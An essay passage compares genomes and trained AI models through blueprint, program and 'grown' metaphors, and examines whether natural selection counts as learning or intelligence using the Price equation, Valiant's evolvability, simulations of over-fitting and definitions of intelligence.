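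This answers Nijhout, but it gives up the complete plan of the body inside each cell that many people wanted from the metaphor. It also doesn't fully answer those who regard DNA as data. Engineers can distinguish the robot's program from the hardware that runs it, but in a cell, proteins carry out much of the work that DNA makes possible and also determine which stretches of DNA the cell uses. The biologist Alfonso Martinez Arias goes further in Nautilus' *The Case Against the Selfish Gene* (2023) and calls DNA "the hardware store of the cell". But a hardware store's customer has to know what to build, so this comparison only moves the builder's role from the genes to the cell.

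In *Why Machine-Information Metaphors are Bad for Science and Science Education*, Pigliucci and Boudry (2010) want biologists to drop both the blueprint and the program as metaphors. They argue that conventional software is brittle, because one faulty instruction can stop it working, whereas embryos tolerate many genetic faults and changes in their surroundings. They prefer "developmental encoding", in which each cell responds to local signals and a small set of instructions can produce many different bodies. But this model comes partly from computer science, and researchers test it by writing programs. So the evidence counts more against the blueprint, in which each line stands for a part of the building, than against programs in general.

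Pigliucci and Boudry also complain that machine metaphors help the intelligent-design movement, which holds that living things show the work of an intelligent maker. Bruce Alberts, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, described the cell as a factory full of protein machines, and two leaders of the movement, Michael Behe and William Dembski, quoted him with approval. Behe himself describes "master machines" in the cell that read punch holes in a blueprint, and Stephen Meyer refers in a video to "digital characters in a machine code".

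As Pigliucci and Boudry admit, this doesn't show that the metaphors are bad science. Inferring a programmer from a program relies on Paley's second premise, that only a mind could have arranged parts to do something useful, and it fails for the same reason. A biologist who calls DNA a program is making a claim about what cells do with it, not about whether anyone wrote it. Experiments are needed to find out whether students understand the difference.

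### Why the genome can't list the brain's connections

We can test the idea of a complete plan with arithmetic. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each position holds one of four letters, which takes 2 bits to record. That makes about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. We each inherit two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but they are so similar that the second adds little information.

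A human brain has very roughly 10<sup>11</sup> nerve cells and 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections between them. Specifying which cell a synapse leads to takes about 37 bits, because 2<sup>37</sup> is a little more than 10<sup>11</sup>. A list of all the connections would therefore take 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Even a single bit for each synapse, to record whether it was strong or weak, would take about 16,000 genomes.

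The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this argument in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) and called the limit the "genomic bottleneck". The limit doesn't apply to every animal. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells and about 7,000 connections. Listing those connections at 9 bits each takes about 63,000 bits, and the worm's genome of about 100 million base pairs could hold that list thousands of times over.

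A genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, but it could hold short rules that produce many connections, just as a few lines of code can print a million digits of pi. A rule such as "cells of this type connect to nearby cells of that type" would set up millions of connections at once. So we can't conclude from the genome's size that people learn nearly everything they can do. Zador thinks instead that much of what animals do is inborn, and that the bottleneck helps because only rules that work in many situations will fit through it.

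Zador and his colleagues tested this in artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). They gave each unit in a large network a label, and a much smaller network calculated the strength of each connection from the labels of the two units it linked. Although the small network had far fewer parameters than the large one had connections, the large network sometimes did nearly as well before any training of its own as a fully trained one. On harder problems, the compressed rules also made new tasks easier to learn.

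This shows that a short description can produce a capable network. The researchers found theirs with gradient descent, though, so the result doesn't show that natural selection would find one.

In *The Genomic Code* (2024), the geneticist Kevin Mitchell and the computer scientist Nick Cheney suggest comparing the genome to a *generative model* instead of a blueprint. A generative model is a network that learns from many examples and can then produce new ones of the same kind. In the type they have in mind, one part of the network compresses each picture into a few numbers, and another part turns such numbers back into a picture. They liken evolution to the first part and the growth of the embryo to the second.

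No number in such a model has to represent a particular part of the picture, such as a left ear, and changing one number can alter many parts at once. Geneticists likewise find that most traits depend on many genes and that many genes affect several traits, whereas the blueprint metaphor suggests a closer match between individual genes and individual traits.

The comparison fits evolution less well. A generative model calculates its few numbers from the picture itself, but apart from some chemical marks that can pass to offspring, bodies do not send information about themselves back into the DNA of eggs and sperm. Mayr thought the inheritance of acquired characteristics became "quite unthinkable" once one pictured it as such a transfer.

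### What engineers write and what training sets

AI developers also write much less than their product contains. nanoGPT, a small project by the programmer Andrej Karpathy, defines a language model in about 300 lines of code and trains it with about 300 more. Together with the standard software it relies on, this code can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, whose values are set by training rather than typed in by a programmer.

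Engineers therefore program the model's architecture (the arrangement of its units and layers), the loss, and the software that collects, filters and orders the data, but not the learned parameters.

This makes it hard to say what in a trained model corresponds to a genome. If the genome corresponds to the few hundred lines of code, training corresponds to an animal's learning during its life. If it corresponds to the learned parameters, as Mitchell and Cheney's comparison suggests, training corresponds to evolution. Anyone who argues from genomes to AI, for instance from whether a genome could encode fitness as a goal, has to specify which correspondence they mean.

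Some people in AI avoid the word "programmed" and say that models are "grown". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that these systems "are grown more than they are built". He credited the saying to his co-founder Chris Olah and compared the process to growing a plant or a colony of bacteria. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) "Grown, Not Crafted".

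We can test this metaphor as we tested the others, by replacing the programmer with a gardener. A gardener chooses the conditions but doesn't decide where each cell goes, and may be surprised by what comes up. A listener would be right to infer the same about AI developers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps inside the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it added 36 and 59, one set of steps estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. No engineer had written this method. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school.

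They also found that, before starting the second line of a rhyming couplet, the model already represented possible last words for it, such as "rabbit". When they suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Gradient descent has no foresight, but here it produced a model that chooses words to fit a later word it already represents.

People can understand some of what has grown, though a listener might also infer that nobody can. The same researchers' method gave a satisfying account of what the model did for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Developers can also train a model so that it is easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a network's connections to be zero. They then found small groups of connections that did a particular job,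 such as closing a quotation in computer code with the same mark that opened it. The resulting model was less capable, and they had not yet managed to do this with large models.

The metaphor is most misleading about the seed. An acorn's inherited DNA makes it grow into an oak, even if the gardener wants a beech. A network usually starts pretraining with random parameters, and the same network can learn French or chess depending on the data. Its developers choose what it learns from and what counts as success, but "grown" can suggest that they only tend a model as its own nature unfolds. Unlike gardeners, they can also save copies of the parameters during training and go back to an earlier one if they dislike how the model is turning out.

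## Whether natural selection is a form of learning

Engineers say that a model learns when training adjusts its parameters, and several researchers argue that natural selection learns in much the same way. In everyday speech, something learns when experience changes it so that it does better in similar situations later. The researchers' proofs concern narrower properties, such as following the same equation as a known learning method, so we need to check how much of the everyday meaning each one supports.

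### One rule for beliefs and populations

Suppose a friend has three bags of marbles. In the first bag, 20% of the marbles are red, in the second 40%, and in the third 100%. She picks a bag where you can't see, but you know she picks the first 50% of the time, the second 30%, and the third 20%. She draws a red marble from it. How likely is it now that she picked each bag?

*Bayesian updating* is the standard rule for using evidence to revise probabilities. You multiply each bag's starting probability by its *likelihood*, the chance of drawing a red marble from that bag, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1.

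Now suppose three strains of bacteria make up 50%, 30% and 20% of a population, and a dose of antibiotic spares one-fifth of the first, two-fifths of the second and all of the third. You find each strain's share of the survivors with the same calculation.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability, or share | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood, or fitness | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
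| Product | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Product divided by the total, 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.48 |

If your friend puts the marble back and draws red again, the third bag's probability rises to about 0.75. A second dose of antibiotic also raises the third strain's share to about 0.75. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, the biologist Steven Frank (2025) makes the match exact by setting the likelihood, divided by its average, equal to relative fitness.

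This is a formal equivalence, so whatever follows from the rule alone holds in both cases. If you start by giving a bag zero probability, no number of red marbles will raise it. Similarly, a strain that is absent from the population can't spread, however well it would have resisted the drug. The rule can't add a fourth bag or a fourth strain. New strains come from mutation, which the rule leaves out.

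Other features of the marble case don't carry over to bacteria. Your probabilities are beliefs about which bag your friend picked, but a strain's share is just its proportion of the cells, and the bacteria needn't represent anything about antibiotics. A strain's fitness can also fall as the strain becomes common, whereas a bag's contents don't change as you become more confident that your friend picked it. Two variants can therefore coexist indefinitely, while a person who kept drawing marbles would become more and more sure of one bag.

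### Frank's equation for selection and training

Biologists often want to know how a trait's average value changes, rather than how each type's share of the population changes. The Price equation, named after George Price, gives the change in the average exactly. In the equation, *q* is a type's share of the population, *θ* is its trait value and *w* is its relative fitness. A prime (′) marks values one generation later.

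1. The average trait is the sum of *qθ* over all the types, so the change in the average is the sum of *q*′*θ*′ minus the sum of *qθ*.
2. We can split this change into two parts. The first is the sum of (*q*′ − *q*)*θ*, in which shares change but trait values do not. The second is the sum of *q*′(*θ*′ − *θ*), in which the trait values themselves change between parents and offspring.
3. A type's new share is its old share times its relative fitness, so *q*′ − *q* = *q*(*w* − 1). This makes the first part equal to the covariance of fitness and the trait, a measure of how far they rise and fall together.
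4. A covariance equals the variance of the trait (how widely it is spread) times the slope of the straight line that best predicts fitness from the trait.

For example, suppose a population contains three equally common types, with trait values of 1, 2 and 3 and relative fitnesses of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The average trait value is 2 and the variance is (1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3 = 2/3. Fitness rises by 1/2 for each extra unit of the trait, so the average should rise by 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The new shares are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, which do give an average of 2⅓. If every offspring also had a trait value 0.1 below its parent's, the second part would be −0.1, and the average would rise by only about 0.23.

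Frank extends this to many traits at once, adds a term for chance, and writes the result as

change = metric × force + bias + noise.

He argues that the same equation describes natural selection, Bayesian updating, gradient descent and most other learning algorithms, and that they differ in what each term stands for.

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Force | How steeply fitness rises with the trait | How steeply performance rises with the parameter |
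| Metric | The variance of the trait in the population | The step size, which an engineer chooses |
| Bias | Changes between parent and offspring, such as mutations that mostly lower the trait | None in the simplest method; some versions add momentum from earlier steps |
| Noise | Chance differences in survival and reproduction | None in the simplest method; in stochastic gradient descent, chance in which examples each step uses |

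In the earlier example of gradient descent, the loss (*w* − 3)² has a slope of −6 at *w* = 0, so the force towards better performance is 6 and the metric is the step size, 0.1.

Newton's method, another training method, uses a different metric. It divides the force by the curvature of the loss, the rate at which the slope changes. The curvature here is 2, so the parameter moves by 6 ÷ 2 = 3 and reaches the best value in one step. Frank points out that the main equation biologists use for selection on several traits has the same form, with the population's variances and covariances in place of the curvature.

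However, Newton's method calculates its metric from the curvature of the loss, whereas a population's metric is whatever trait variance it happens to have. If all its members have the same trait value, the variance is zero and the average can't move, no matter how steeply fitness rises.

Selection also uses up variance. In the example with three types, one generation of selection lowers the variance from 0.67 to 0.56, so the next step is shorter even if the slope stays the same, and the population may have to wait for mutation to restore the lost variance. Engineers who write evolution-like programs can avoid this problem. Frank describes one such program, CMA-ES, which is designed to keep enough variation to continue searching.

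### What an identity can prove

Frank says that his law, before anyone applies it, is "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts", and that it is not an empirical hypothesis. He also calls the Price equation a tautology, because it defines fitness by the change that took place. By this definition, a type whose share grew by half has a relative fitness of 1.5, whatever the reason for the growth.

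Frank's equation is true by definition, so it also holds for things that don't learn. Suppose a beach has equal numbers of stones weighing 1, 2 and 3 kilograms, and a storm carries off three-quarters of the lightest, half of the middle ones and a quarter of the heaviest. Relative to the average, the three kinds have survival rates of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so by the calculation above the average weight rises by a third of a kilogram. The stones have a force, a metric and a change in their average, but the beach hasn't learned anything. Fitting the equation is therefore not enough to make natural selection a form of learning.

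We can still derive useful results from an identity. Frank shows, for example, that the rise in average fitness caused by changes in the types' shares equals the variance in fitness. In the example with three types, both are 1/6. The equality holds for bacteria, bags of marbles and stones on a beach. But the calculation treats each type's fitness as constant, so we can't use it to tell whether average fitness will rise in a real population, where fitnesses change as the shares do.

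The identity can also suggest where to look for similarities. Variance in a population plays the same role as the step size in training, so we might ask whether a method for choosing step sizes has a counterpart in biology, though someone would still have to find it.

### Following a slope without measuring it

A more informative proof would start with two procedures that look different and show that they lead to the same place. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, do this for gradient descent and *neuroevolution*, which trains a neural network by random mutation. Their version uses a single network:

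1. Calculate the network's loss.
2. Mutate the network by adding a small random number to every parameter.
3. If the loss has not risen, keep the mutation. If it has risen, keep the mutation with probability e<sup>−*βd*</sup>, where *d* is the size of the rise and *β* sets how strict the test is. Otherwise, undo the mutation.
4. Repeat.

They prove that as the mutations get smaller, the network's average path approaches that of gradient descent. The step size is *βσ*²/2, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the mutations, a measure of their typical size.

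The loss (*w* − 3)² helps show why. Suppose *w* starts at 0, *β* = 1 and, for simplicity, each mutation moves *w* up or down by exactly 0.01. Upward mutations lower the loss, so the procedure always keeps them. Downward mutations raise the loss by about 0.06, and the procedure keeps about 94% of them. The average movement is (0.01 − 0.94 × 0.01) ÷ 2, or about 0.0003 upwards. By the formula, the matching step size for gradient descent is 0.01² ÷ 2 = 0.00005. The slope is −6, so gradient descent would also move *w* up by 0.0003.

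The mutation procedure never calculates a slope, but harmful mutations survive a little less often than helpful ones, and the difference is larger where the slope is steeper. So the blindness of mutations doesn't by itself show that mutation and selection must work differently from gradient descent.

Selection and gradient descent still differ in practice. Each mutation in the example is more than 30 times as large as the average movement, and a single run wanders around the path that the average of many runs would follow. Gradient descent takes the average step directly. With billions of parameters, nearly all the movement from a random mutation is wasted.

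The proof also relies on assumptions that living populations don't meet. It assumes a single network instead of a population, a loss that depends only on the network's parameters, and mutations close to zero in size. Whitelam and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the match also appears with mutations of finite size, in both shallow and deep networks. But they say that more complicated kinds of neuroevolution, such as those that use communicating populations or change a network's layout, do not correspond to simple gradient descent. Evolution in animals has similar complications, since sex mixes genes and some mutations duplicate whole genes. The result therefore links gradient descent to a very simple process related to natural selection, and extending it to real organisms requires a further argument.

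### Which abilities can evolve in a reasonable time?

Random search would eventually find any mechanism a cell could use, but it might take longer than the age of the universe. In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant treats natural selection as a restricted kind of learning in order to work out which mechanisms it could find sooner.

In his model, an organism encounters conditions that are each either present or absent, and it has to respond to every combination of them. The *ideal function* is the list of best responses to these combinations. For example, suppose that a cell can encounter sugar, oxygen, heat and acid, and does best to make a certain protein only when both sugar and oxygen are present. The list is a fact about which responses would help the cell, and neither the cell nor anything else represents it.

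The cell's current rule might be to make the protein whenever sugar is present. Its *performance* is the average score over all its experiences, with +1 for each response that matches the ideal and −1 for each that doesn't. If the 16 combinations of conditions are equally common, the rule is wrong only in the 4 that have sugar but no oxygen, and its performance is (12 − 4) ÷ 16 = 0.5.

Mutation then produces a pool of variants. In Valiant's example, a mutation can add a condition to the rule, remove one, or swap one for another.

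| Rule | Right | Wrong | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar (the current rule) | 12 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Sugar and oxygen | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Sugar and heat | 12 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Oxygen | 12 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Heat | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Always make the protein | 4 | 12 | −0.5 |

Organisms have a limited number of experiences, so very small differences in performance don't show up reliably. Valiant therefore sets a *tolerance*. A variant counts as beneficial if it beats the current rule by at least the tolerance, and as neutral if it does about as well. If the pool contains any beneficial variants, one of them takes over. Otherwise a neutral variant does, which may be the current rule itself. With a tolerance of 0.1, only "sugar and oxygen" is beneficial here. If that mutation didn't arise, the cell might drift to "oxygen" or "sugar and heat" and mutate again from there.

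A class of ideal functions is *evolvable* if this process gets close to any function in the class from any starting rule, using a population, number of experiences and number of generations that grow only polynomially with the number of conditions and the accuracy required. For n = 50 conditions, a polynomial such as n<sup>2</sup> is 2,500, while an exponential such as 2<sup>n</sup> is more than a million billion.

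Valiant proves that *monotone conjunctions* are evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally common. These rules, such as "sugar and oxygen", require every condition on a list to be present. As long as a rule lacks a required condition, some mutation improves it, though the rule may also pick up needless conditions. Once it contains every required condition, dropping a needless one improves it. The number of generations needed grows only slightly faster than the number of conditions.

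Even so, such a rule may not evolve quickly in nature. In Valiant's proof, the number of experiences needed to compare variants grows as the sixth power of a ratio, the number of conditions divided by the permitted error. For 50 conditions and an error of 0.1, that is 500<sup>6</sup>, or about 16 million billion. That many would be enough, and fewer may do, but at this size the polynomial is larger than even the exponential 2<sup>50</sup>. "Evolvable" describes how the number of experiences grows, and biologists would need other evidence to estimate that number for a particular cell.

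### Why selection misses some patterns

Selection does much worse with *parities*, rules that depend on whether an odd number of the conditions on some list are present. Suppose the cell should make the protein when one or all three of sugar, oxygen and heat are present, but its current rule counts only sugar and oxygen. This rule is right whenever heat is absent and wrong whenever heat is present, so its performance is exactly zero. A rule that looks only at acid also scores zero. Selection therefore can't favour the first rule over the second, even though the first has two of the three correct conditions and the second has none.

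Changing the form of the cell's rules wouldn't help. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, explains that when all combinations of conditions are equally common, different parities are uncorrelated. Any one rule can therefore have a correlation of 0.01 or more with at most 10,000 parities, while 50 conditions allow more than a million billion. A population that can detect differences of 0.01 might have to test over 100 billion rules to find one that does noticeably better than chance.

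A computer can learn the same parity from little more than 50 random examples. Each example lists the conditions present and the right response, which shows whether an odd number of those conditions are on the hidden list. Each example is therefore an equation, and with enough of them the computer can solve for the list using school algebra.

Parities are therefore learnable but not evolvable in Valiant's sense, because the feedback differs. The computer is given the right response in each case. In Valiant's model, selection depends only on the total score, as if a student got her exam mark without finding out which answers were wrong.

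The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman made this limit exact in 2008. A *correlational statistical query* is a question about how closely a proposed rule matches the ideal one, answered only to within some tolerance. As Reyzin reports, Feldman proved that a class of functions is evolvable exactly when an algorithm can learn it efficiently from such questions alone. Proving that every evolvable class can be learned this way is easy, because performance already measures how well a rule matches the ideal. For the converse, Feldman showed that yes-or-no questions about whether the match exceeds some level are enough, then constructed an evolutionary process that simulates those questions through mutation and selection.

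So in this model, natural selection is a form of learning, but a weaker one than a computer can use. How much weaker depends on the method it is compared with. Most machine learning methods, including a noisy version of gradient descent, can work from *statistical queries*, which also allow questions about the examples themselves, such as how many have a certain property and a certain right answer. Like selection, these methods fail on parities. When the algorithm knows how common each combination of conditions is, statistical queries give it no advantage over selection. When it must cope with any distribution, they allow it to learn some things that selection can't, such as a half-space, a rule that adds up weighted inputs and responds if the total passes a threshold, much as a simple unit in a neural network does.

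Feldman's equivalence allows mutation to be any efficient random calculation, however contrived, so it shows what some imaginable organism could evolve, not what copying errors in DNA will produce. The negative results are safer to apply, because a limit that holds for every imaginable kind of mutation also holds for the real ones. Valiant admits that parity functions may look unnatural in biology, and says his theory predicts this.

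The model also has one fixed ideal at a time. Valiant suggests that complex mechanisms evolve in stages, with each stage supplying inputs for the next. A cell might first evolve several simple rules, and later a rule that combines their results. Each stage has to help the cell when it arises. Sex could speed this up. Reyzin describes work by Varun Kanade in which recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes, lets a population test many questions in parallel and so evolve in fewer generations.

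### How past environments bias new variation

In Valiant's model, mutation keeps producing the same kinds of change no matter how long evolution continues. The computer scientist Richard Watson and his colleagues argue that selection can also alter which variants tend to arise, and that it does so the way a neural network learns.

Their argument concerns *gene-regulatory networks*, in which the products of some genes raise or lower the activity of others. Suppose an insect has one gene for forewings and one for hindwings, and its environment alternates between favouring both pairs and favouring neither. Selection doesn't consistently favour having either gene on or off. But a mutation that makes the hindwing gene switch on and off with the forewing gene helps in both environments, so it spreads. After that, a single mutation that switches on the forewing gene also produces hindwings. The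 insect's offspring now tend to vary between two useful forms, both pairs of wings or neither, and few have only one pair.

The new connection records that the two traits were useful together. Many neural networks learn similarly, by strengthening connections between units that are active at the same time. The World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016), an article for general readers, compares neural connections, which change in the direction that increases reward, with genetic connections, which change in the direction that increases fitness. *Evolutionary Connectionism* makes the stronger claim that selection for useful correlations between traits is equivalent to a known kind of reinforcement learning.

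This fits the everyday meaning of learning better than the Bayesian rule does, because past experience changes how the system responds to something new. Mutations to the DNA are still blind, but the network turns them into bodies that are more likely to be useful. Whether they are useful depends on whether future environments resemble past ones. If the environment began to favour forewings without hindwings, the connection would hinder adaptation.

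Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, suggest that such results might help explain how lineages become better at evolving, how ecosystems become organised, and how separate organisms combine into a new kind of individual, as single cells once did to form animals. They offer this as an opinion, and also suggest that learning might explain why evolution's designs appear intelligent.

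Selection acts on the members of each species in an ecosystem and doesn't choose between whole ecosystems for how well they work. *Evolutionary Connectionism* compares the changes in relations between species to *unsupervised* learning, in which a network picks up patterns without any reward. On this account, an ecosystem could come to "remember" a combination of species that has often occurred, but the combination isn't necessarily good for any of them.

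*Evolution by natural induction* (2025) argues that some biological networks could adapt without natural selection. Networks that meet certain basic conditions can store patterns, recall them and solve difficult problems, and natural selection might sometimes only preserve the solutions they find. The paper concludes that the process is viable and that systems from metabolism to ecosystems have the potential for it. To show that this process has shaped an organism, someone would have to find an adaptation and rule out selection as its source.

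### A simulation of over-fitting

If evolution learns as neural networks do, it should also fail as they do. A network that trains too long on a few examples often memorises their accidental details and then does badly on new ones, which is called *over-fitting*. In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) looked for over-fitting and the same remedies in simulated evolution.

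Their simulated creatures looked like insects built from four parts, such as antennae, forewings and a tail. Each part consisted of four features that had to match for the part to work. Eight combinations of parts formed a family of possible targets. The researchers selected for only three of these, one after another, and then checked whether the evolved gene network could produce the other five. To do this, they held the network's connections fixed, started it from thousands of random states of gene activity, and counted the forms that resulted.

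With 24 million generations in each run, the outcome depended on how often the environment changed:

- When the target changed every 2 generations, the network settled on one form that matched none of the three targets. It was a compromise that did best on average.
- When the target changed every 4 million generations, the network produced only the first target.
- At 2 million generations, it produced the first two.
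- At 40,000 generations, it produced all three, and occasionally three other members of the family that selection had never favoured.

No rate of change made the network produce all eight. The researchers then fixed the rate at 20,000 generations and tracked how well the network matched the past targets and the whole family. At first both improved. Later, the match to the past targets kept improving while the match to the family got worse, as happens when a model overfits.

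Engineers can reduce over-fitting by adding random noise to the training examples, so that the model can't fit their details exactly. When the researchers made the targets slightly noisy, the network produced unseen forms more often, although it began to over-fit later. Engineers can also penalise strong connections in a model. Reducing fitness for strong connections between genes gave a similar improvement, which lasted.

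The network did best under a penalty that favoured fewer connections, producing all eight forms. The four features within a part had matched in every environment, so the connections between them were useful enough to outweigh the penalty. Connections between different parts reflected only which parts had happened to occur together in three examples, and the penalty removed them. When the researchers set the penalty too high, it removed the useful connections too, and the network learned nothing.

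They also tested whether these networks helped creatures adapt. They kept the connections fixed and gave each creature up to 2,500 generations to reach a target. Creatures that had evolved with noise or with a penalty on connections reached it faster. Without the penalty that favoured fewer connections, the creatures could not reach one of the targets.

Fitness in the simulation depended only on the current target and the current cost of connections, so the network's ability to produce a form it had never needed does not show foresight. Kouvaris and colleagues make the same point about machine learning, in which a model can predict new cases well without seeing the future. The new forms were useful because the researchers had built all eight targets from the same parts.

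The experiment is good evidence that lessons from machine learning can predict what a simulated population will do, but weaker evidence about animals. The simulation represented the whole population by a single average genotype and kept a mutation only if it raised fitness. This is close to the strictest version of Whitelam and colleagues' mutation procedure, which keeps only mutations that don't raise the loss. They had shown that this version follows a form of gradient descent, so we should expect the simulation to behave like machine learning. The researchers also defined the measure of fitness, as engineers define a loss, and chose targets with independent parts. Engineers already knew that favouring fewer connections works well for such targets. Real environments may not share parts so neatly.

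The lessons biologists take from machine learning can also change. Kouvaris and colleagues borrowed the machine-learning rule that a network with more connections than it needs tends to over-fit. In *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, Frank (2026) starts from the later discovery that very large models often generalise better than smaller ones, which overturned this rule. He compares an animal that recognises the exact outline of a rattlesnake with one that recognises snakes in general. He argues that lineages with more complex gene regulation should find general solutions more easily, and that this may have been a major driving force in the history of life.

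The two proposals don't strictly contradict each other, because selection can still penalise connections in a large network. But a biologist guessing which species will adapt well would look for simpler regulation under one proposal and more complex regulation under the other. Frank's proposal also needs an explanation of how the complexity spread. Either it had some immediate benefit or the lineages that happened to have it outlasted the others. To settle either proposal, biologists would have to measure how quickly species with simpler and more complex gene networks adapt to conditions their ancestors never met, because further comparison with machine learning can't provide that evidence.

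## Whether an optimisation process can be called intelligent

A process can learn in Valiant's sense and still not be what most people would call intelligent. The AI researcher Shane Legg collected 71 definitions of intelligence (18 from dictionaries, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers). Yudkowsky complains in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that the definitions from dictionaries and psychologists are "mere black boxes containing human parts", which makes them of little use for judging something that isn't human.

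Natural selection and gradient descent are usually *optimisation processes*, which reliably move a system towards states that rank high on some criterion, whether or not anything represents that criterion. Every such process is intelligent under some definitions of intelligence, but under others natural selection doesn't qualify or scores very low.

### Intelligence as search and selection

The mathematician Alan Turing wrote in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* that intellectual activity "consists mainly of various kinds of search", a remark quoted in Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming (the practice of evolving computer programs). He also described an evolutionary search for combinations of genes, with survival value as the criterion.

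In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered how to write a program that could converse like an adult. He estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people might need fifty years to finish it at that rate. He proposed instead making a simpler machine, like a child's mind, and teaching it. If it learned badly, the experimenter would try another. Turing compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

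Turing expected the experimenter to be faster than evolution. Survival is a slow way to measure an advantage, and a person can judge a machine without waiting for it to leave descendants. An experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can also choose a change that is likely to fix it, whereas evolution relies on random mutations.

Turing attributed the intelligence to the experimenter and used evolution as an example of search without intelligence. Intellectual activity could be mostly search without every search being intelligent. Gradient descent has one of the experimenter's advantages, because the slope of the loss indicates how to change each parameter. But the slope is only reliable for small changes, and computing it doesn't require anyone to understand what is wrong with the model.

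W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist who studied control and feedback in machines and animals, used a definition that is much easier to meet. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), he set aside the "real" nature of intelligence and asked where the answers to problems come from. He argued that producing answers is easy. The equation cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 1 has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50, about 73 yes-or-no choices specify it. If we record each molecule's turns to the left or right as yes or no, the sequence for the equation occurs more than 100,000 times a second in a cubic centimetre of air.

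Ashby took intelligence to be the power of appropriate selection. A mathematician selects true equations, whereas the air produces false ones just as readily and so is not a mathematician. Ashby measured selection in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Someone who chooses between two plumbers makes a one-bit selection, and a secretary who then finds the chosen plumber's number among 50,000 in a directory makes a 15.6-bit selection.

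This example also shows how a small selection can set off a larger one. Ashby used the same idea in his homeostat, a machine with four needles and about 300,000 random combinations of settings. It changed its settings until the needles were stable at the centre, then stopped. Ashby had specified where the needles should rest, but hadn't worked out which settings would keep them there.

Ashby saw "the closest formal similarity" between such machines and Darwinian selection. By his definition, natural selection is intelligent, and so is gradient descent, which makes a far larger selection than the engineers who wrote the code. But Ashby also pointed out that a garden sieve selects stones from soil. If a sieve is slightly intelligent, calling natural selection intelligent tells us very little about it.

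### Success across many environments

Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a more demanding definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measure it as

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses each action from everything observed so far.
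- μ is an environment, a rule that returns an observation and a reward after each action. E is the set of environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, so simple environments count for more.
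- Σ means adding up the results over all the environments, and Υ is the agent's score.

Suppose there were only two environments, one that takes 3 bits to describe and one that takes 5, so that their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns a reward of 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.2 in the other scores 0.8/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.106. An agent that earns 0.4 in the simpler environment and 0.9 in the other gets more reward in total but scores only about 0.078.

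We can't calculate a score for natural selection until we decide what counts as its reward. Average relative fitness won't work, because it is always one. Selection can reduce the number of organisms, so that is not an obvious choice either. For example, taller trees spread by shading their neighbours, but a forest of tall trees may put more resources into trunks and less into seeds than a forest of short ones. The score could therefore vary greatly with the goal we ascribe to the process.

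The formula is easier to apply to gradient descent, because engineers have written down a loss. We can treat the training procedure as an agent that proposes parameter values and gets back the loss and its slope. It would do well where the loss changes smoothly with small changes to the parameters, and badly on problems such as parities. The trained model is a separate agent with its own score. A network that only plays chess would do well in very few environments, even if the procedure that trained it works in many.

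Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, since no program can find K for every environment. The formula also doesn't penalise slowness, so an agent that took longer than the age of the universe to choose each move would score as highly as one that made the same moves immediately.

### Counting the cost

Yudkowsky's definition does account for the resources a process uses. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) first measures how much the process achieves by taking the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the actual one and expressing it in bits. Hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits. Dawkins's program, which reached one particular line out of about 10<sup>40</sup>, achieved about 133 bits.

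He then divides the optimisation power by the resources used. Going through all 10<sup>40</sup> strings in order would also reach the line and exert 133 bits, but we should call it far less intelligent because it would take so many more attempts. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) adopt the definition for this reason, and specify that the optimisation must work across many domains. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a person who has watched both could build a dam with a honeycomb structure.

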